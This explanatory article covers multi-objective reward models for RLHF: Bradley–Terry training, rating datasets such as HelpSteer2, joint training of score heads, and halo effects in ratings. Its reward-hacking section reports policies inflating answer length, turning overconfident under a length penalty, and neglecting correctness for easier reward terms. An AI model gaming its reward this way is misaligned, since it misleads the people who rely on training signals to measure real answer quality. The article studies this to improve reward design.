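# Multi-objective reward models: combining scores for helpfulness, correctness and style, and calibrating them to human satisfaction

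## What is a reward model, and why give it several scores?

A reward model scores a language model's answers to prompts. Developers fit it to human or machine judgements of answers, then train a language model to give answers that get higher scores. Most reward models return one number per answer, but a multi-objective reward model returns several, one for each criterion, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity.

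Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) asks the reader to choose between two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can't check which poem is better the way it can check who is president, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. People can still usually tell which of two answers they like better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices as training data.

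### From judgements to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often didn't do what the user asked. They first fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired labelers. This made the model's answers good enough to be worth comparing, so they could then begin RLHF itself.

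The first step is to collect judgements. For each prompt, a labeler from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The second step is to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a head, a small output layer that returns a single number. They trained this network to give the higher number to the answer the labeler had ranked higher. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers whose rankings they were trained on, about as many as a second labeler would have, and 69.6% of the choices made by other labelers.

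In step three, the language model, now called the policy, answers a new prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no new human labels, which is much of its appeal. A deduction from the reward, called the KL penalty, keeps the policy close to its starting point. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, in 85% of comparisons. They preferred InstructGPT even when it had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

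According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams that run these systems in production keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts. RLHF is also no longer the only method used in the later stages of training. Lambert describes it alongside a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can verify, as in mathematics, with RLHF used mainly for style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure.

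### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

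Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training on the comparison changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected. A choice of A therefore widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If labelers pick A in 73% of such cases, these changes cancel on average when the gap is one point, so it settles there.

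The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero. A more serious limit is that giving each answer one number forces the answers into an order. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that cycle.

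### Putting the reward to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means sampling n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the language model, but it requires generating n answers for every one the user sees.

Reinforcement learning instead does the work in advance, by changing the policy. It calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than some baseline, then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict the reward, and it clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, doesn't need that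 network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. An answer therefore gets a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's average, however good or bad the group is overall.

Both algorithms usually work with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its common form the policy earns

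$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy's probability for that answer and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting model's. The charge grows when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how steep it is. Lambert finds the penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, though many developers who train on verifiable answers switch it off.

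The same measure of distance from the starting model applies to best-of-n. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which puts even the best of 405 answers only about 5 units away. According to Lambert, PPO typically moves the model much further.

### Reward hacking

Distance matters because the reward only approximates the quality of the answers. A policy trained to raise its score may do so without improving what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward scores higher on new prompts too, but the higher score doesn't reflect better answers.

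Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preference data. On one set, WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions.

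Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers themselves. Length can't explain the whole result, because the length-only policy wrote only 118 tokens on average and still beat a baseline that picked the longest of eight answers. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty, by ruling out padding and repetition, pushed the length-only policy towards more descriptive text.

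Newer models also learn to write longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with GRPO against a learned reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When the researchers changed the reward so that long answers earned less, the same model scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not depend on the extra length. Without that change, the 4-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its score on a second chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers there grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

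Subtracting a penalty for length, the obvious fix for a reward model that favors long answers, sometimes replaces one bias with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used such a penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions, and held steady on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both effects. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. It does show that a single score is hard to fix when its makers can't see what else contributes to it.

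### Reasons for separate scores, and their price

The clearest argument for giving a reward model several outputs is that a single score hides the reasons behind it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% due to an answer's helpfulness and 60% due to its length. The total alone wouldn't reveal this bias, but a developer who sees the separate scores can spot it and take length out of the sum. InstructGPT's labelers marked answers on eleven yes-or-no points, including whether an answer made up facts, but the reward model learned only from their rankings.

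The importance of each criterion also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of safety, which should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student wants help with algebra. A single-score model has to learn these shifts from comparisons that aren't labeled with how much each criterion counted.

Separate scores also give developers more control over which criteria take priority. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, and Ouyang and colleagues had to choose between them. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because that was what they cared about most. With a single score, the priority is built into the labels, so a developer who changes their mind must collect new ones. If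 each criterion has its own score, it may be enough to change a weight, the number that multiplies a criterion's score before the scores are added.

Several scores might also be harder to hack, since a policy has to do well on all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They added scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity to an ordinary single score. Under PPO, the combination resisted reward hacking better than two existing defences. Under best-of-n, it did worse than the single score alone. Zhang and colleagues blame the attribute scores, which came from a weak model and made the combined score worse. The benefit seems real, but it depends on how good the extra scores are.

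Good ratings on several criteria take more work to collect than simple comparisons. A labeler makes one decision when comparing two answers, but ten when rating both on five criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between careful human ratings, which are hard to gather in quantity, and ratings by language models, which are plentiful but less reliable. Models with several scores have therefore often learned from much less data than single-score models, and have often scored answers less well.

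Using several scores also requires a rule for combining them, because best-of-n needs a single number to rank answers, and PPO and GRPO need one to compute an advantage. A weighted sum is the simplest rule, but it has a known weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models to use tools, describes a reward that added five terms, one for correctness and four for good conduct, such as keeping costs down and avoiding redundant steps. Good conduct was often easier to achieve than a correct answer and earned points even when the answer was wrong, so the policy had an incentive to neglect correctness. Rubrics also need a rule for combining scores. In this newer practice, which Lambert describes, a language model writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and a judge marks the answer against it.

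Even with a sensible rule for combining scores, the total may not reflect how satisfied users are. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labelers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the users wanted. A reward model usually learns from labelers' preferences, which are different from users' ratings and from users' decisions to come back the next day. Anyone who builds a multi-objective reward model therefore has to decide how to combine the separate scores and check whether the result tracks what users report or do.

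## How are separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and style learned?

A reward model can learn a separate score for correctness only if its training data include judgements of correctness. Usually, people or a language model rate each answer on each criterion, and the reward model learns to predict the ratings that new answers would get.

### Ratings by people

The chip maker Nvidia built a public dataset of human ratings on several criteria, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It holds 21,362 rated answers, two to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and most of the answers came from Nvidia's own models. The researchers left out non-English prompts and, because the raters weren't programmers, prompts containing code.

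About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the answers, with at least three rating each one. Two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Raters saw the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to give a much better answer a clearly higher rating.

Annotators rated five criteria from 0 to 4, using a written description of each score. For helpfulness, a 4 means the answer is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". For correctness, a 2 means "a mix of correct and incorrect information". Coherence covers clarity and consistency. The other two criteria, complexity and verbosity, describe style, and a higher rating isn't necessarily better. A complexity of 0 means a child could follow the language, and a 4 means an expert could have written it. Verbosity runs from as short as possible to long and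 wordy, relative to what the prompt asked for.

In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Both get 4 for correctness.

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

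| Criterion | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Agreement rose partly because Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines. But they also discarded about half of the ratings by removing raters who often disagreed with others, keeping only the three closest ratings of each answer, and dropping prompts on which raters still disagreed widely about helpfulness. Removing disagreement automatically raises kappa, so the final figures overstate how well two raters would agree on a new answer. Even after this filtering, ratings for coherence and complexity are much noisier than those for helpfulness.

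More careful rating seems to have helped. Nvidia's earlier dataset, HelpSteer, had over 37,000 answers but only one rater for each. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would get about 50%. The model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. HelpSteer2 also has different prompts and better answers, so the improvement isn't all due to more careful rating.

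### Ratings by a language model

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate 255,864 answers, twelve times as many as HelpSteer2 contains. GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness, using scales from 1 to 5 with written descriptions. It received all four answers to a prompt at once, which helped it apply the same standard to each, and gave a reason for every rating.

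Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgement with that of three students on 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, because ties were allowed. By this measure, GPT-4 could replace a student about as well as another student could. But the students only compared answers, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4's ratings for truthfulness or honesty are right.

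Asking for four ratings may help even if the reward model will return only one score. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's four ratings and another on a single overall grade. The two predicted human choices about equally well on three test sets, but on a fourth, WebGPT, the first was right 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. The separate criteria may not explain the difference, because GPT-4 gave each overall grade without seeing the other answers.

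It isn't clear whether human or machine ratings produce the better reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, and on UltraFeedback, which has machine ratings. Gemma 2B scored 55.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 50.6% after training on UltraFeedback, which they cite as evidence for human ratings. But the larger Mistral-7B scored higher with UltraFeedback (76.3%) than with HelpSteer2 (66.0%). The larger network may have made better use of the extra data in UltraFeedback, but two networks are too few to tell.

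### One network, several heads

To predict several ratings at once, developers usually attach several heads to one language model. The model reads the prompt and the answer, and at each token it computes a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the one at the last token can reflect the whole answer. Every head multiplies this hidden state by its own list of weights and adds up the results:

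$$\hat{s}_k = w_k^\top h(x, y)$$

Here $h(x, y)$ is the hidden state at the end of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $w_k$ holds the weights of the head for criterion $k$, and $\hat{s}_k$ is the predicted rating. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over the rated answers:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2$$

where $s_k$ is the rating that the answer received and $K$ is the number of criteria. Suppose raters gave an answer 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the heads predict 2.5 and 2. The helpfulness error adds 0.25 to the loss and the verbosity error adds 1. If raters gave a 2 to half of some very similar answers and a 4 to the rest, the loss is lowest when the head predicts 3. A head trained this way therefore estimates an average rating.

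The heads contain only a tiny share of the model's parameters. Most of the learning happens in the shared network, which has to produce a hidden state from which every head can compute its score. One pass through this network is enough for all the scores, so adding another takes little extra compute. Training on ratings for one criterion can also change the scores for another, because both depend on the same network.

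Wang, Dong and colleagues think a model that must predict verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. That is plausible, but the extra heads don't necessarily make the model better at choosing between answers.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Treating the higher-rated of two answers as the chosen one turns ratings into the pairwise comparisons that the Bradley–Terry model needs, but it loses information. On a scale from 1 to 5, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, or a pair rated 4 and 5, where both answers are good. Tied pairs are lost. When Wang, Dong and colleagues made pairs from HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, only 7,221 of about 10,100 training prompts were left.

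Ratings can also miss differences between answers, since two answers can both be rated 3 when one is better. To compare ratings and comparisons fairly, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons that raters had made alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After rating two answers, a rater said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to declare a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time.

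The researchers then trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways:

| Training data and method | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Ratings on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |
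| The same, but with comparisons derived from the ratings | 92.9 |

Multiplying each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to the strength of the preference, makes a strong preference count three times as much as a slight one. With this weighting, training on comparisons worked about as well as training on ratings. Training on both worked best, unless the comparisons were derived from the ratings. Derived comparisons added nothing, presumably because they contained no new information.

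Most of these differences are small. Sampling error on RewardBench is about half a point at these scores, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports only the best RewardBench result among several saved versions of each model. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose the weights for the five-criterion model's scores, which gave it a further advantage, but it still didn't beat the model that learned only helpfulness. So the four extra heads gave developers more information about each answer without making the model better at picking the right one.

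A second experiment gives stronger evidence that real comparisons are worth collecting. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. A policy trained on the real comparisons scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval and 52.8 on Arena Hard, while one trained on comparisons derived from the ratings scored 32.6 and 47.7. Language models judged the responses in both benchmarks.

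### Training on both at once

The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* returns only one score. Zhang and colleagues wanted to use plentiful comparisons to improve the separate scores too. Their method, SMORM, gives one network an ordinary single-score head and a set of criterion heads, and trains them together:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top [h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)]\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(w_k^\top h(x', y') - s_k\big)^2$$

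The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, where $w_S$ is the single head and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The second is the squared error on a rated answer $y'$. Each part is averaged over its own dataset, and the two datasets needn't share any prompts or answers. After training, the final score can be the single head's score, the plain mean of the criterion scores, or an average of the two. With HelpSteer2's criteria, a plain mean rewards verbosity and complexity.

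#### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem concerns answers that do well on the single score. It assumes that:

- the hidden states are bounded in size;
- the training data vary in every direction of the space of hidden states;
- the criterion ratings, taken together, don't tend to fall as the single score rises;
- both kinds of head have reached their best possible weights.

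There are then constants $c \geq 0$ and $\varepsilon \geq 0$ such that, for every answer,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{s}_k \;\geq\; c\, r_S - \varepsilon$$

where $r_S$ is the single score. If $c$ were 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, an answer with a single score of 4 would have a mean criterion score of at least 1.8. A higher single score raises this minimum.

The guarantee may be too weak to matter. The constant $\varepsilon$ grows as the criterion heads diverge from the single head, and nothing in the joint loss keeps it small. If it were 3 in the example, the guaranteed minimum would be −1, which is below the lowest score on HelpSteer2's scale. The theorem also applies only to the mean, so an answer could score badly on correctness and offset that with high scores on other criteria. The third assumption, that ratings and preferences broadly agree, already amounts to much of the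 conclusion.

A second theorem is that, with enough data, joint training reduces the prediction error of both kinds of head, because each dataset adds information about the shared network. The proof assumes that the network can fit both datasets together as well as it could fit each one alone. Experiments are needed to test whether real networks come close enough to meeting this assumption.

#### Accuracy of the scores

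The largest gain came with Mistral-7B. Its criterion heads scored 66.0% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 alone, and 79.9% when trained jointly on HelpSteer2 and 40,000 comparisons. Nearly all of the improvement was in ordinary chat (71.8% to 94.4%) and safety (54.3% to 83.6%), while difficult chat and reasoning each rose by less than two points. Joint training also improved the single head, which scored 77.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained on the comparisons alone.

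The joint model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons that the other model wasn't, so the 13.9-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the joint loss. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with comparisons made from HelpSteer2's own ratings. Joint training raised the criterion heads' score from 51.3% to 56.8%, so the joint loss seems to help even without new data, but much less. The gain came mostly from reasoning, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 55.8% to 50.7%.

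#### Resistance to reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the joint model resists reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts. They trained Gemma 2B reward models on 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and on a matching part of HelpSteer2. The policy, also Gemma 2B, then answered prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. One test trained the policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts, without a KL penalty. The other used best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, with up to 405 answers to each.

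Attribute scores from a separately trained model improved quality under PPO but reduced it under best-of-n. Joint training improved quality in both tests, and by more than any competing method. ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, did slightly better under best-of-n but got worse under PPO. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved under PPO but got worse under best-of-n. The joint model worked about as well when only its single-objective head supplied the reward, so the criterion heads seem to help mainly by shaping the shared network during training.

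When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with stronger reward models based on Mistral-7B, neither GRM nor the ordinary single-score model showed clear reward hacking, though the joint model still did best.

In all these tests, the "gold" scores that measured quality came not from people but from another reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. If the gold model and the reward model being tested shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the effects of that bias would count as an improvement. In a separate check on 500 prompts, also without human judges, GPT-4o preferred policies trained with the joint model's single head to those trained with an ordinary reward model in 71% to 76% of comparisons.

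Zhang and colleagues also used the criterion heads to examine how the ordinary reward model failed, by scoring answers from the policies during PPO. When the ordinary reward model supplied the reward, scores for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When the joint model's single head supplied it, all five scores rose. The first result fits the usual pattern of reward hacking. The second is weaker evidence, because the heads that scored the answers share a network with the head that supplied the reward.

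### Judging answers against a rubric

A language model can also produce separate scores by judging each answer against a rubric, which removes the need to train a head for each criterion. Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method described in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), bases the rubric on the question and a reference answer.

The main advantage of rubrics is that their criteria can vary by question. HelpSteer2's heads score every answer on the same five criteria, whereas a rubric for a medical question could include whether the answer mentions a particular side effect. Adding that criterion takes no new ratings. But good rubrics are hard to produce in large numbers, as *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. According to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), judges also often read an answer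 without checking it against other evidence.

The judges also make mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on rubrics for research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in even the best. Weaker judges were sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Checking several rubric items at once saved effort but reduced accuracy. Majority voting helped, but each added vote helped less than the one before.

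These errors can affect training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge changes the trained policy even if the rubric stays the same. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy's average rubric score on 81 prompts rose by 0.039, to 0.795, with the judge that had supplied its rewards, but by only 0.023 with a different judge. The second judge scored newly sampled answers, so chance may explain part of the difference.

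Rubrics still require detailed labels. Most systems rely on large or proprietary models as judges, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether much smaller ones are good enough. Testing this requires a label for each answer on each criterion, which is the kind of data HelpSteer2's raters produced.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers some evidence on how judges compare with trained heads, because it also tested versions of its Llama model trained to explain in writing which of two answers was better. These judges scored between 86.1% and 88.4% on RewardBench, below every score-based model trained on the same answers. They compared pairs without a rubric and learned from only about 6,600 examples, so rubric judges in 2026 may well do better. A written judgement can require generating hundreds of tokens, while a head needs about as much computation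 as generating one.

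## Do the separate scores measure different things?

A head learns to predict the ratings in its training data, whatever those ratings reflect. If raters give confident answers higher marks for correctness, the correctness head will partly measure confidence. That would undermine the main reasons for having separate scores. For example, setting the weight on verbosity to zero won't stop the combined score from rewarding length if the correctness score also rises with length.

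Scores for different criteria can rise and fall together for three reasons. Raters may let their overall impression of an answer influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. An answer may also be good in several ways at once, because a writer who understands a subject tends to be both accurate and clear. The reward model may also predict several ratings from one easy cue, such as length. Halo effects and shared cues make a score misleading, but correlated scores are not a fault if the qualities themselves go together.

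### Correlations among the ratings

Nvidia measured how closely each criterion correlates with helpfulness in both of its rating datasets, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and HelpSteer2 (Wang and colleagues). A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise together in a straight line.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
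| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same rating. In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their unrounded correlation), and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises that only to 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%. Verbosity and complexity have little to do with helpfulness, so the heads that predict them have something different to learn.

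These correlations depend on which answers people rated. HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent, averaging 3.6 out of 4, so coherence could explain less of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think correctness became more important for the same reason. But correctness also varied more among HelpSteer2's answers, which tends to raise its correlation with helpfulness. HelpSteer2 also averaged several raters' scores, which would raise the correlation too by reducing random noise.

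We can't distinguish between the three explanations using the correlations alone. Wrong answers are usually unhelpful, so accurate ratings would produce a high correlation. The same people rated both criteria, so a halo effect, where a rater's opinion of one criterion influences their score for the other, would also produce one. The definitions also overlap, since in HelpSteer a correct answer has to include all the pertinent facts, which is part of being helpful. We also can't tell from the ratings which cues a network will use to predict them.

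A rough calculation suggests that the raters account for some of the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. Agreement between two HelpSteer2 raters was 0.79 for both criteria. If that figure is treated as a correlation, the average ratings of two separate three-person panels should correlate at about 0.92 when both panels rate the same criterion. Yet helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 when one panel rates both. A halo effect could explain the excess, but so could raters who overlook a factual error and therefore score both criteria too high. The excess is small, and having different people rate each criterion would be a much better test.

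### Halo effects in people and language models

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers and experts look for errors. Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that experts found, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The instruction to be less assertive also raised the share of faulty refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate assertiveness. Still, a correctness head trained on such ratings would learn to reward assertiveness.

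Measuring a halo effect requires separating it from real correlation between traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, did this by fitting a statistical model to the scores and correlating the residuals, the part of the scores the model didn't explain. On one set of essays, the residual correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters, with a median of 0.19 for language-model judges. On another set, they were 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters, with a median of 0.37 for the language-model judges. Both groups therefore showed a halo effect, though it was generally smaller in the language models. The human raters' raw correlations between traits were higher, at 0.54 to 0.74, but the study attributes most of that to real differences between essays.

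One common precaution is to have a judge assess each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main experiments. This takes more work because the judge has to read the answer once for every criterion.

Criteria that overlap can still be worth keeping, because they can be most useful in the few cases where they disagree. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 among five criteria on 210 attempts at consulting tasks, and concludes that the criteria probably measure only two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still added information about whether the work was acceptable.

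### Style varied, correctness fixed

To find out which cues a reward model uses, researchers have to change one property of an answer and keep the rest the same. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for style, using 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers, so a reward model usually can't pick the right one by recognising a stronger model's writing. People checked the facts in the chat answers, and the code and mathematics answers were checked using unit tests and known solutions.

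Each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison.

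A factual error can have little effect on a reward model's score. In one example, a model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These three respond to style quite differently:

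| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. SOLAR was biased towards plainer answers. Nemotron, which Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2's five criteria, depended less on style than Skywork did. But it is also more than 40 times as large as Skywork, so the separate criteria may not be the reason.

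Liu and colleagues also plotted Nemotron's correctness scores against its verbosity scores. The correctness head clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the two groups' scores largely overlapped. If the heads measured what their names suggest, right answers would score higher for correctness at any length, and long answers would score higher for verbosity whether they were right or wrong.

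Even the success in safety may come partly from easier cues. The right answer is often to refuse a harmful request, and a refusal looks very different from compliance. In addition, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so its style could have helped distinguish them.

The failure in mathematics and code could occur because the head follows style instead of correctness, or because it can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Nemotron's overall accuracy was only about 60% in both domains, so the second cause probably contributes, especially in code, since Nvidia filtered prompts containing code out of HelpSteer2. Nemotron had scored 93.7% on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which doesn't control for style in this way. A high score on an ordinary benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a correctness head can recognise correct reasoning.

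### Newer reward models

Scores on RM-Bench have risen since 2024, but not by much for small reward models. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model with five heads, compared with 70.0% for a Skywork model of about the same size. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general language model acting as a judge, scored 79.9%. These averages combine easy and hard comparisons, so they don't show how much style still matters.

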